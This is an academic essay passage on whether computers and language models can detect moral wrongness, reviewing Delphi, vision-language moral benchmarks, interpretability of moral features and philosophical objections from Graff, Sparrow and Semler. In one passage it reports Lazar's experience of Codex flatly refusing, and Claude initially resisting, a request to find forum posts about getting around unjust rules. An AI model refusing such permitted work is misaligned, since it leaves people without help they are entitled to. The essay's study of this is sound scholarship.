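Suppose someone types Marta's account of the prison into a computer, and the computer prints that the guards were cruel. Theories of moral knowledge differ on what it would take for the computer to have detected their cruelty.

Philosophers who think reliability is enough for knowledge set the lowest standard. They require only that the machine's verdicts reliably match the moral facts, as a smoke alarm goes off when there is smoke, however the machine works inside. The inferential account is stricter, because the verdict must follow from sound bridge principles and accurate information about the guards. Programmers can supply the principles, but then someone has to know that they are sound.

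On the attentional view, the machine would have to pick out the details that matter, such as the hourly wakings, from the many that don't. Software could do this without representing anything as wrong. (Language models contain components called attention heads, which bring information from earlier words into the processing of later ones. They have little in common with Joan's attention to the woman on the subway except the name.)

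Contentful moral perception and the emotional account require the most of a machine, because both start from experience. If a machine has no experiences, wrongness can't be part of what it experiences. It might still represent wrongness, if a state has content whenever it carries information about the world. But defenders of moral perception wanted the way an act *appears* to an observer to justify her belief, and a state that nobody experiences can't do that. On Hutton's view, a machine would need to feel horror at what the guards did, not just have a list of things that horrify people.

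A program could count as detecting cruelty if detection requires only reliability, but not if it requires experience. Engineers can work on reliability, inference and attention without first settling whether machines have experiences.

### From a camera to a verdict

If Harman's passer-by were a camera linked to a computer, the processing would have four steps:

1. *Input.* The camera records the brightness and colour of each point in the scene.
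2. *Extraction of features.* Software finds youths, a cat, a liquid and flames, and works out who is doing what.
3. *Moral classification.* The system labels the act as wrong or acceptable, or gives it a score.
4. *Output.* The system prints a sentence, sounds an alarm or stops a robot.

A system that classifies the cat as a cushion fails at the second step, and one that recognises the cat but labels the act harmless fails at the third. We often can't tell from the output alone which step failed. The system may also be right by luck, for instance if it labels every fire as wrong.

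A system whose programmers build the two middle steps separately fits the inferential account well, because it first establishes the non-moral facts and then applies something like a bridge principle. A neural network, which learns by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until its answers match its training examples, may have no clear boundary between these steps. It is more like Werner recognizing a piano by ear, without any belief about how the sounds and the instrument are connected.

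### Rules and the features people choose

Early researchers in machine ethics mostly wrote the moral step as a rule of the form "if a case has features F1 to Fn, do action A". Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, gives the example of MedEthEx, a program by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson that applied four principles of medical ethics. One question it handled was whether a doctor should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change the patient's mind. People scored each option by how far it satisfied or violated duties such as avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. The program used cases on which ethicists agreed to derive the rule that the doctor should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either harm the patient or deprive him of a great benefit.

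The Andersons later generalised this method in a program called GenEth. An ethicist describes a dilemma, says which features each action has and to what degree, and states which action is better. GenEth then searches for a principle that gives the right answer in all the cases entered so far. To test the results, the Andersons gave 28 multiple-choice questions to each of five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (about 88 per cent) matched the system's.

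Anyone can read such a rule and object to it, which is an advantage over the information below the level of belief that Werner describes. But people still do most of the perceiving. Someone has to talk to the patient to find out whether his refusal is autonomous, and someone has to decide that autonomy is a feature worth scoring. If the ethicists leave out a feature that matters, the program can't detect the omission. Brophy also thinks such systems are too rigid to handle unusual cases and the details of context, which is similar to McDowell's view of rules for kindness.

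In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini took the opposite approach and trained a small neural network to judge moral cases without giving it any rules. Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, had suggested that people could learn to judge cases without using moral principles and that neural networks might show how. Guarini trained the network on short descriptions of killing and letting die, which specified such things as who acted, the motive and the consequences. He labelled each case acceptable or unacceptable, then tested the network on new cases.

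Guarini concluded that a system might classify fairly difficult cases without consulting explicit principles, but that principles best explain how someone *reclassifies* a case after reflection. This supports part of Williamson's view that people can judge cases before they have principles. However, Guarini had already chosen what the descriptions contained, so the network learned how to combine motive and consequence but didn't discover that they matter.

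### Delphi

Delphi applied this kind of learning on a far larger scale, using everyday language instead of a few chosen features. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* as an experiment in teaching a language model to predict people's moral judgements. The public could try it online and sent it more than four million queries.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give the fullest account of how Delphi worked. They started with UNICORN, a language model with 11 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that could already answer common-sense questions. They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgements from four existing datasets. Most of the judgements came from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Given a short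 description of an act, Delphi classified it as good, bad or a matter of discretion and added a phrase such as "it's rude".

Delphi was often sensitive to small changes in wording. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. To measure its accuracy, the researchers had three crowdworkers assess each of its answers to a sample of 1,000 new items from the Norm Bank. By majority vote, the crowdworkers accepted 92.8 per cent of the answers.

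OpenAI's general-purpose language models did worse than Delphi on the Norm Bank, with GPT-3 scoring 60.2 per cent and GPT-4 79.5. Jiang and colleagues conclude that such models have only a limited moral sense and need explicit moral teaching. But in their own results, GPT-3 rose to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included some worked examples, which was higher than GPT-4 scored without any. A few examples are unlikely to have taught GPT-3 morality, but they could have shown it what kind of answer the test required, which may explain much of the gap. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on only a thousandth of the training examples, so it probably owed much of its ability to its earlier training on ordinary text.

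Visitors to Delphi's website soon found failures, including racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, and the institute behind it added a disclaimer and then terms that users had to accept. Delphi classified spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. It also classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

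To measure Delphi's biases, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of the sentences, most often for poor and homeless people. The figure fell to 0.2 per cent when the wording was "*should* have the right". The original wording could refer to what happens in the world or to what ought to happen, so some of the rejections may have been about the former.

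The researchers built two successors to Delphi. For Delphi+, they collected people's corrections of Delphi's answers to about 78,000 queries from the public website. Delphi+ rejected human rights about half as often as Delphi. The second, a hybrid system, combined Delphi's verdicts on an act, its parts and its paraphrases with ten moral rules such as "do not kill", then looked for the verdict that left the fewest contradictions. When Delphi was neutral about genocide for the greater good, the hybrid could reject that verdict because it conflicted with the others. The hybrid did 3.7 percentage points better on such provocative queries and 2 points worse on the Norm Bank.

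Chatbot developers now mostly shape moral behaviour while training a general-purpose model. They reward answers that human raters prefer, or train the model to follow a written set of principles. A separate moral classifier like Delphi is no longer the usual way to get a verdict from a machine, though newer tests still use material from the Norm Bank.

### What agreement with people shows

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive, meaning that it predicts people's moral judgements and is not meant to give the moral truth. A high score shows that people's verdicts follow a pattern, and that a system can learn this pattern without anyone stating it. This is some evidence against the strongest reading of McDowell's claim that nobody can codify virtue, since someone without moral sensitivity could use the software to get many new cases right. McDowell could reply that the Norm Bank contains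 mostly easy cases, and that the network works only because it copies the judgements of people who have that sensitivity.

A high score is much weaker evidence that a system judges acts correctly, because a system less accurate than the crowdworkers can get the same score as one that is more accurate. Suppose that every act is either right or wrong, and that the crowdworkers judge correctly 95 per cent of the time. A system that agrees with them 92.8 per cent of the time disagrees on the other 7.2. If the crowdworkers are right every time they disagree with the system, it is correct in 95 − 7.2 = 87.8 per cent of cases. If the disagreements include all the crowdworkers' mistakes, the system is wrong in only 2.2 per cent of cases and correct in 97.8.

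In a society that accepted slavery, a system could agree with nearly everyone and still be badly wrong. Faraci raises the same problem about Diane, whose automatic responses came from her culture. To show that a network tracks moral facts, we need a reason to think that the people who labelled its examples were tracking them. Agreement with people is decent evidence on subjects where that is likely, such as whether gratuitous cruelty is wrong, but on the bullfight it may only reflect which spectators the researchers asked.

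### Why reading a scenario isn't seeing a scene

Delphi received sentences, so a person had already done much of what moral perception involves. To write "helping a friend spread fake news", the author must have worked out that the two people are friends, that the news is false and that these facts are worth mentioning. A camera pointed at the same event would record someone tapping on a phone. If a sentence mentions that a woman on the subway is struggling with her bags, a reader who would have overlooked her, as John did, has nothing left to notice. (Tests with irrelevant details added to the scenarios put back part of this difficulty.)

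Writers also choose evaluative words. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example could describe the same behaviour as "vulgar" or as "refreshingly simple", and a machine that read her description would probably judge the behaviour as she did. So success with written scenarios is evidence about the moral step, but very little evidence about whether a machine could extract the right features from a scene.

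### Moral judgement from pictures

Vision-language models take both pictures and text as input, so researchers can test more of the process. Early results were poor. *REVAL* (2025) reports how well 26 models judged whether pictured behaviour was morally wrong. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest, at 73.1 per cent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o at 71.0. All the others scored between 48 and 59, where guessing would give about 50. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *MM-MoralBench* that more than twenty models differed markedly from human consensus, and that making models larger brought diminishing returns.

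Many such tests combine a picture with words, and a model may get the answer from the words alone. The Moralise dataset helps with this problem because its labels record whether the text or the image mainly conveys the violation (*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, 2026). *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) removes the captions from 1,264 real-world images before thirteen models judge them. This is closer to the situation of Harman's passer-by, because no caption indicates which part of the picture matters.

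In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use a picture when people do. They generated 8,444 images and wrote several possible actions for each, about 22,000 in total. Three people rated how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 5, and said whether they had relied on the text, the image or both. In one example, someone accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger, which sounds risky. The picture shows a visibly overheated person, a concerned older adult and a public place in daylight, and people rated the action as neutral. The annotators said the image had affected their judgement in more than four-fifths of cases.

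The researchers then took pairs of actions for the same image that people had rated at least one point apart, and checked whether six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, put them in the same order as people had. The models did so between 53 and 62 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. A human annotator agreed with the other two about 72 per cent of the time. The models did worst when one action depended on the picture alone and the other on the picture and text together.

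The models also explained their ratings. For actions where people had relied on the image, between 54 and 79 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, relied on the text or on nothing in particular. An automatic checker classified the explanations, and it agreed with human checkers only about 72 per cent of the time. When an explanation seemed to rely on the image, the researchers replaced the image with a grey patch and asked for the rating again, and it often stayed the same.

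This is good evidence that a model can describe a scene accurately even when the scene doesn't affect its verdict. But it concerns only inputs and outputs, and Park and colleagues say that it doesn't show what the models rely on internally. The comparison with humans is also imperfect, because the annotators reported for themselves what had influenced them, and Väyrynen's two wine tasters suggest that such reports can differ even when people are doing the same thing.

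In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same dilemmas in three forms: as text, as a picture, and as the model's own description of the picture. In some dilemmas, the model had to decide whether to sacrifice some people to save others. With text, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10 per cent of the time when acting would save one person and kill ten, and about 60 per cent of the time when it would save ten and kill one. With pictures, it chose to act 30 to 35 per cent of the time, regardless of how many people would be saved or killed. LLaVA, an older open model, changed the most, almost never acting with text but almost always acting with pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent.

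The descriptions gave results much like the original text, so extra detail can't explain the whole change. Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures trigger something like fast human intuition, which overrides slower reasoning. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation, and the change could also have occurred because developers had done most of the models' safety training with text. The pictures also included the dilemma in writing, inside a scene drawn like a video game. Since the models had to read the dilemma, the results show that the form of the input affects moral choices, but they don't show how well a model would recognise a wrong from sight alone.

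Both experiments used still images. In De Freitas and Alvarez's collision study, a timing difference of milliseconds changed whom people blamed, and a still image would not have shown that difference.

### Moral concepts inside language models

If a system has a state that represents wrongness, researchers should be able to find it and test what it does. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers and changes this list layer by layer until it can predict the next word. Researchers may find a pattern in these numbers that differs between moral and immoral sentences. This is only a correlation, because the model might never use the pattern. Researchers have to change the pattern to find out whether it affects the output.

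One method, called steering, adds a chosen pattern *v* to the model's numbers *h*:

*h′ = h + αv*

The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α pushes in the opposite direction. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method to test whether patterns for broad kinds of moral concern affect what models do. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses steering to control how much the context affects a model's choice, for instance when the hostages in a story become "your family". If steering changes the answers, the pattern can affect them, but the model may not normally rely on it. Removing the pattern is a better test of whether the model relies on it.

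Even a pattern that affects moral answers may not be specifically moral. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examines this possibility in 14 fairly small open models. The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two. Some pairs concerned morality, such as "comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking a crying child at the playground". Others concerned manners (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227 on which the raters largely agreed.

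In each model, the researchers had already identified the ten attention heads that seemed most important for moral answers. When they disabled those heads, the model's preference for the better version of a moral pair typically fell by about a fifth. The preference fell by almost exactly the same proportion for the other norms. When the prompt left out the word "morally", disabling the heads had as large an effect on pairs that didn't involve anyone's conduct, such as winning or losing a raffle.

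| Part of the model | What it mainly responds to | Effect on moral answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attention heads | Better and worse of many kinds, especially concerning people | Large, but just as large for non-moral norms |
| Pattern linked to moral words | Whether morality or another standard is at stake | Removing it or swapping it for another standard's pattern weakens the preference by 2–11% in seven of eight models |
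| Features that had seemed moral | The word "morally" in the prompt | Removing them changes moral and non-moral answers alike |

The features in the last row came from a technique that breaks a model's numbers into simpler components. They responded almost as strongly to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as to a phrase about a moral matter. Earlier researchers had often called a component moral because it distinguished moral sentences from neutral ones, but this result shows that that test can easily mislead.

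Liga and colleagues also used the heads' output to identify which of five standards a pair involved. They were right 83 per cent of the time, but they could do the same with ten heads chosen at random. The models clearly contain information about which matters are moral, but that information had only a small effect on their verdicts, which came mostly from a general ability to tell better from worse.

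The result fits better with the view, which some psychologists hold about people, that judging a theft and judging a rude remark take the same ability. It gives little support to the view that moral perception requires a state representing wrongness in particular. The result may not apply to the largest current models, and all the inputs were text.

### Brophy's functional criteria

Brophy thinks people deciding whether to use a language model in morally important work shouldn't wait for answers about its inner states. He assumes these systems have no consciousness or genuine moral understanding, and asks whether they reliably behave as a human moral agent would. He proposes ten criteria for artificial moral agents of this kind.

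Some concern the system's judgements. *Moral concordance* is agreement with widely accepted principles and norms, and *context sensitivity* is responding appropriately to the details that matter in a situation. *Normative integrity* means keeping to a defined set of values, and *metaethical awareness* includes respect for the variety of moral views. *Moral imagination* is the ability to contribute moral ideas that go beyond the training data.

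Other criteria concern control. *System resilience* means that the system can withstand attempts to make it misbehave, *corrigibility* means that people can correct it, and *functional autonomy* means that it can operate independently within ethical limits. *Partial transparency* requires some insight into how the system reaches decisions, but not a full account. *Trustworthiness* combines several of the other criteria. Brophy illustrates the list with imagined dilemmas for a driverless bus, and admits that many of the criteria are hard to measure in real settings.

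The list corrects one weakness of Delphi's test by making agreement with people only one of ten criteria. But concordance and imagination can conflict. When a system departs from accepted norms, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it has improved on them or made a mistake, so someone still has to judge the new idea on its merits.

Brophy also accepts that a language model may construct its reasons after reaching a decision. He thinks the test is whether people can examine the reasons and find them good. That test may be enough for deciding whether an act was justified, but not for deciding whether a machine detected what was wrong. The driverless bus might give an injured pedestrian as its reason for stopping, which would be a good reason. But if the bus would have stopped with a grey patch in place of the camera image, it didn't stop because of the pedestrian.

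## Arguments that machines cannot perceive moral truth, and replies

If a driverless bus brakes for the wrong reason, engineers can try to improve it. Some philosophers think that no such improvement would give a machine moral competence, the ability to reach right decisions in a wide range of situations. Joris Graff, in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024), builds on McDowell and other philosophers in Aristotle's tradition. His argument has four steps:

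1. Moral competence requires moral sensitivity, which nobody can reduce to rules.
2. Systems that apply fixed rules therefore lack it, because they are too rigid for situations that differ in unforeseen ways.
3. Systems that learn from examples may generalise from them wrongly, because they do not share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, the common needs, reactions and practices that lead people to take an example in the same way.
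4. We usually notice when another person has misunderstood a moral lesson, but with a machine we lack the signs we normally rely on.

One of Graff's examples is a care robot. Suppose such a robot looks after an elderly widower, and its programmers give it a rule to go away when he tells it to. One morning, his voice slurred by a stroke, he tells it to go away. The programmers add an exception for changes in his voice, and the robot then refuses to leave him alone when he has been crying over a photograph of his wife.

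Engineers could train a care robot on recordings of good carers. Perhaps in most of the recordings where a carer quietly left the room, the patient was silent and facing the window. A human trainee would understand that the carers were giving people privacy. The robot might learn to leave anyone who is silent and facing a window, including a man too weak to call for help. The recordings fit both lessons equally well, but the trainee picks the right one because she knows what it is like to want to be alone.

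Graff thinks artificial moral agents may still be feasible in limited domains of public morality, where sensitivity plays a smaller part. A program that manages a hospital waiting list, for instance, should apply published criteria in the same way to everyone, and a good carer's tact could lead to favouritism there.

### Asking a network for its reasons

The fourth step was more convincing when neural networks produced only labels. Guarini's network could classify a killing as acceptable or unacceptable, but nobody could ask it why or talk it out of a mistake, as people can with a language model. The philosopher Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, describes looking for forum posts by people who wanted to get around unjust or absurd rules. OpenAI's Codex flatly refused to help him. Anthropic's Claude was also reluctant, but it explained why and became more willing once he addressed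 its concerns.

That is one person's experience, but it shows that some networks can respond to questions and objections in words. If the widower's robot contained a language model, its trainers could ask why it had left the room. They could also give it new cases, as Marta did with Tom to find out whether he had understood what was cruel about her prison.

It is hard to know how far to trust a model's moral answers. Lazar points out that current models can easily produce ad hoc justifications for any side of a problem. People also make up reasons after the fact, but we have long experience of how their explanations relate to what they do next. He thinks a system's stated reasons would be a better guide to how it will behave if its judgements about many different cases were coherent. Coherence would matter most in situations unlike those in its training, where machine learning is known to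 be weakest.

Language models also affect the third step. They learn from a vast number of descriptions of grief, privacy and tact by people who share the human form of life. Reading these descriptions may be enough to rule out the silliest lessons from the recordings, though it isn't the same as sharing that form of life. Until about 2022, Lazar thought most technical work on machine ethics was a waste of time, because the systems were nowhere near having the morally informed perception that even basic moral skill requires. He now thinks the best systems, by all appearances, have it.

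So Graff's argument no longer works if it depends on our being unable to question or correct a network in words. A system could still have learned the wrong lesson in a way that nobody has yet thought to ask about. So could a human trainee, though other people are more likely to anticipate a trainee's mistakes.

### Words with a life behind them

Robert Sparrow's objection would apply even to a machine that never learned the wrong lesson. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he imagines Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live another decade with a reduced quality of life. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher, though he has often put his own family first. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. He installs an app that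 predicts, very accurately, what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice, and sleeps well that night.

Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate compound interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who takes a mechanic's advice about his car. Brian and Charles are sensible, because it doesn't matter who does the sum or finds the fault. Adam should have thought more deeply about his decision. He is also still responsible for it, since any remorse he later feels will be about what he did, not how the app reasoned.

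Sparrow explains the difference with an idea from Gaita, the philosopher who learned from a nun how condescending he had been. Some people have something to say about a moral matter because of how they have lived, and they stand behind their words, while others can say the same sentence glibly. A thought that is profound from a morally exemplary person may be banal printed on a tea towel. We tell these speakers apart partly by their history and partly by their face, body and tone of voice.

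Sparrow argues that a machine has no life that could show it understands what it is to lose a father, and no face that could express that understanding, so we could not tell a wise machine from a foolish one. Where we can't draw this distinction, he argues, neither word applies, so machines can advise us only in the way a book can. He adds that a machine can't face a moral decision as its own, because we can't make sense of a machine feeling remorse. He suspects that if a machine ever had the expressive body and the place in our daily lives to change this, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine.

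The story of Adam doesn't establish all this. Suppose he had telephoned Gaita's nun and done what she said without thinking about it. She has as much moral authority as anyone, but he would have been just as shallow. Hills can explain what is wrong in both cases, because in each Adam accepts a verdict without understanding the reasons for it. The app is also an odd example of machine judgement, since it only predicts what human experts would say.

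### Authority and knowledge

Sparrow's argument is much stronger as a claim about authority than as a claim about knowledge. Suppose a different app asks Adam some questions and suggests that he has been treating his own exhaustion as a reason to let his father die. He thinks about it and realises it is true. He could have read the same thing in an unsigned letter. Neither the app nor the letter has the authority to speak to him about his father, and he might resent hearing it from a machine. But the suggestion is still correct, and he can check it for himself.

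A witness like Marta has access to the facts, moral sensitivity and personal standing. Sparrow shows that a machine lacks standing, because it has suffered nothing and has nothing at stake. A machine's lack of standing doesn't settle whether it can pick out the facts that matter.

Sparrow would object that we can calculate how reliable an engineering adviser is, but not how reliable a moral adviser is, because moral questions are personal. But people do judge reliability in moral matters. Peter, who recognises only blatant sexism, has good reason to believe the women he knows when they say something is sexist, because they are better at detecting sexism than he is. He could conclude this from their record without knowing their life stories.

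Gaita offers Sparrow a better reply. He holds that being sentimental or shallow about a moral question is itself a way of getting it wrong, not just a cause of wrong answers. If so, an app could give Adam the same verdict as a wise friend and still not see the situation properly, as the friend does, because seeing it properly includes seeing it with sorrow. This resembles Lord's view that people who rely on testimony lack appreciative knowledge. A machine might then know which choice is right but be unable to appreciate why having to choose is so terrible.

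### An adviser that uses its owner's principles

A machine would not need moral authority if it made no moral claims of its own. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu 2017) proposes software that starts from the user's principles and ranks her options by how well they fit those principles. Someone who cares about the environment may not know what her paper cup is made of or where a bin's contents end up, and a shopper who wants free-range eggs may choose them by the picture on the box. The software would collect the missing information. For users with no worked-out moral theory, it could also ask about various cases and derive rules from their answers.

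Giubilini and Savulescu base the artificial moral advisor on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary being who knows every non-moral fact and can consider them all at once. The observer is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise normal. In Firth's theory, calling an act wrong means saying something about how such an observer would react to it. The advisor would come closer to this ideal than people do, but its verdicts would take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to go to that restaurant". In Sparrow's terms, it is more like Charles's mechanic than Gaita's nun.

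The artificial moral adviser that Giubilini and Savulescu propose is limited to the principles its user gives it. They argue that it would perform the same functions as moral emotions, and do it better, because it would be free of prejudice. But Fred, the utilitarian in Hutton's example, had decided that slavery would be justified in some rare cases, and an adviser working from his theory would have agreed with him. Fred's horror at *Roots* convinced him that his principle was wrong, which this adviser could not easily have done.

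They could reply that the adviser would also help people reach reflective equilibrium, in which they have adjusted their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. The adviser might have shown Fred that his theory conflicted with nearly everything else he believed about cruelty, but he would still have had to decide which to give up. Adam would get even less help, because he already knows the facts and is torn over how to weigh his father's life against those of three strangers.

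### Moral agency without experience

Fred's horror is a reminder of a more direct argument against machines, that they can't perceive wrongness if doing so requires felt experience. This argument assumes that machines have no experiences, which philosophers have no agreed way to test.

Many people conclude more broadly that an unconscious machine could not be a moral agent. Semler (2025) rejects this in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. She defines a moral agent as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does, and consciousness as the felt quality of experience, such as how pain feels. She accepts that a moral agent's information must be available to its memory and reasoning, but thinks this can happen without consciousness.

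She examines four capacities that moral agency requires. The first is intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and so bring a passport when travelling to Zurich, without the belief feeling like anything. The second is having moral concepts. An agent that had never felt pain would lack part of the concept of pain, but it could still know that those in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects behaviour.

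The third capacity is responding to moral reasons. The agent must notice what matters morally, treat it as a reason and decide differently when the reasons change. People often feel moved by a reason, but they can also act on one that stirs no feeling in them, and feelings such as fear and frustration mislead them. The fourth capacity is moral understanding, which Semler takes to consist of Hills's six abilities, none of which seems to require feeling.

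Semler's opponents argue mainly that machines lack moral concepts and moral understanding. Raffaele Rodogno imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but she would not grasp how colours affect people's moods. He thinks someone without moral emotions would similarly fail to grasp part of what wrongness is. Semler answers that the woman still has the concept of red and can learn that blue makes people feel calm.

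Carissa Véliz makes a more modest objection. She thinks we need some sense of what pleasure and pain are to be competent moral agents, though we don't need to have felt every kind of pain. Semler replies that we understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. This doesn't answer Véliz, because we still know what it is for something to hurt, and that may be why we care whether octopuses feel pain.

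Semler admits that her examples involve people who are already conscious and that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. So her claim is partly speculative, and she aims mainly to shift the burden of proof to her opponents. She does show that many arguments against artificial moral agents depend on an assumed link between feeling and understanding that nobody has properly explained.

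Even if she is right, a machine could be a moral agent without perceiving wrongness in the felt sense. Semler thinks it doesn't matter how an agent gets morally relevant information, so a machine might recognise pain from brain activity or learn of it from a report. But if people first discovered that pain is bad by feeling it, the machine is relying on their discovery, like a colour-blind decorator who always chooses the right paint by reading the labels.

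In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems are not moral agents because they have no mental states, and so can't act intentionally, and because they show only minimal moral competence. The claim about competence is partly empirical and dates from January 2025, so later systems could prove it wrong. She also objects to letting AI systems make moral decisions because this replaces moral actions with mere behaviour, even when the results are reliable. Her case against their moral agency does not rest on their lack of consciousness, but she thinks an unconscious moral agent could not fill some roles in the moral community. One might doubt, for example, that it could forgive anyone.

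### What a competent machine would mean for sentimentalism

Sentimentalists hold that morality, or our knowledge of it, depends on feelings. Lazar asks whether a system that had moral competence but no feelings would be a counterexample to their view. The answer depends on the form of sentimentalism.

Some sentimentalists make a claim about what wrongness is, for example that an act is wrong if people with suitable feelings would disapprove of it. This claim is compatible with a machine judging wrongness competently. The machine could learn to predict what would horrify decent people without feeling horror itself, just as an instrument can match paints without seeing colours, even if colour depends on how things look to people.

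Others say that to *judge* an act wrong is to feel disapproval of it. They would have to deny that a machine without feelings makes moral judgements, however sensible its answers. But if the machine could also explain its answers, apply them to new cases and withdraw them when someone found a mistake, this denial would start to look like a dispute about the word "judgement".

A third form of the argument, which includes Hutton's view, is that people come to know right from wrong through their emotions. Language models learn from text by people who have felt guilt, anger and pity, so they may owe their moral competence to other people's emotions. Similarly, a historian can write accurately about an earthquake by relying on letters from people who lived through it. A counterexample would be a system that became morally competent without learning from anyone who had feelings, and it is hard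 to see how anybody could build one.

Lazar also raises the opposite possibility, that a model's moral judgements depend on circuits that work like emotions. This might support sentimentalism if the circuits did for the model what anger and pity do for people, such as directing attention and changing verdicts. But a model could have acquired such circuits by learning to imitate emotional people, whether or not emotions are a source of moral knowledge, so the finding would be more direct evidence of how people write about morality than of how they gain moral knowledge.

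### Judges and defendants

Graff's argument seems to leave room for machines in law, a public domain with written rules and a duty to treat like cases alike. But van Grunsven (2026) argues in "How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress" (*Minds and Machines*) that legal AI may damage the moral perception of the people who use it.

Van Grunsven uses "moral perception" unusually broadly, to mean seeing and responding to other people as beings who have minds and whose lives matter. A parent does this when she feels her child shivering and wraps him up. Following Murdoch, van Grunsven thinks that people can get better at it. For example, a parent who isn't autistic may gradually learn to understand the gestures of an autistic child. Van Grunsven also draws on enactivism, a theory that treats perceiving and thinking as activities of living bodies with needs.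 She thinks machines can't perceive people in this way, partly because people can't affect them.

Van Grunsven argues that modern law, at its best, helps people see one another better. Modern law arose partly from revulsion at state torture. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which brings disabled and non-disabled people together at work. In a courtroom, the judge has to face the defendant as a particular person with a history.

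Automation could undermine this in several ways. Fewer judges would meet the people whose cases they decide. Software needs data it can count, so it may leave out whatever is hard to quantify about someone's life. A program that predicts decisions from past rulings will tend to repeat them, whereas human judges change their minds, and younger judges replace them when they retire. Law schools might also spend less time training students to attend to the details of a case. The European Union's AI Act says that the final decision must remain with a human, but van Grunsven doubts that this is enough, because people tend to defer to what a machine recommends.

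Most of this is a forecast, and she doesn't cite any experiment in which judges saw defendants less clearly after using such software. Some of her evidence also counts against her argument. In the ten years after the disabilities act took effect, employers won 92 per cent of court cases under it, so human judges don't guarantee that people will become more visible. In 1984, a reform of American sentencing tied federal judges to a grid so mechanical that officials wrote a simple program to apply it. This suggests that rigid rules cause at least part of the problem, with or without AI.

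Her argument has an advantage over Graff's and Sparrow's because it could succeed even if machines gave perfect verdicts. A judge who always had the correct answer available might stop looking carefully at the defendant, much as a driver who relies on satellite navigation may never learn the streets. Van Grunsven tentatively suggests a better use for the technology. Software could review a judge's decisions and point out where she seems to have misperceived certain kinds of people, without needing to perceive anyone itself.

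### Patterns that people have missed

Software that can find one judge's blind spots might also find blind spots that everyone shares. In *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis*, Zgliczyński-Cuber (2025) suggests that specially designed AI systems, which he calls ethical resonators, might detect moral patterns that culture, history and biology prevent people from noticing. The proposal is theoretical. Such a system would first find regularities in moral cases, then general rules, and finally "meta-patterns" that connect the rules of different traditions. One part would suggest patterns, and another would test their consistency using logic or explicit rules.

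To count as a meta-pattern, a structure must appear in different cultures, be internally consistent, yield judgements about new cases and remain stable over time. These conditions are too weak to separate moral insight from widespread error. The belief that women should obey men has appeared in many societies and lasted for thousands of years. It is consistent enough, and people have easily applied it to new cases.

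Zgliczyński-Cuber recognises that several incompatible patterns may fit the same data and that some will be spurious. He proposes further checks, but each has a weakness:

- Researchers could see whether independent systems, with different designs and training data, find the same pattern. But if all the data come from human writing, the systems may agree because they have absorbed the same mistakes.
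- They could test whether a pattern predicts how moral opinion will change. But a good prediction tells us where opinion is going, and opinion sometimes gets worse.
- Experts in ethics could assess a pattern without knowing whether it came from a person or a machine. This removes prejudice for or against machines, but the experts might reject exactly those findings that go beyond what people already think.

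Another objection is the old problem of getting from what people value to what they *ought* to value. Zgliczyński-Cuber suggests that meta-patterns could have authority because they harmonise people's interests in a way that maximises well-being and minimises suffering. But this standard is itself a contested moral principle, and people would have to accept it before they could use it to check the machine.

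The easiest findings to check would be those people could recognise for themselves once they were pointed out. Suppose a system detected that people in many traditions condemn a lie told to a stranger but excuse the same lie told to a patient, and that nobody has given a good reason for the difference. Doctors and patients could discuss whether there is one without having to trust the machine, because it would only have raised the question.

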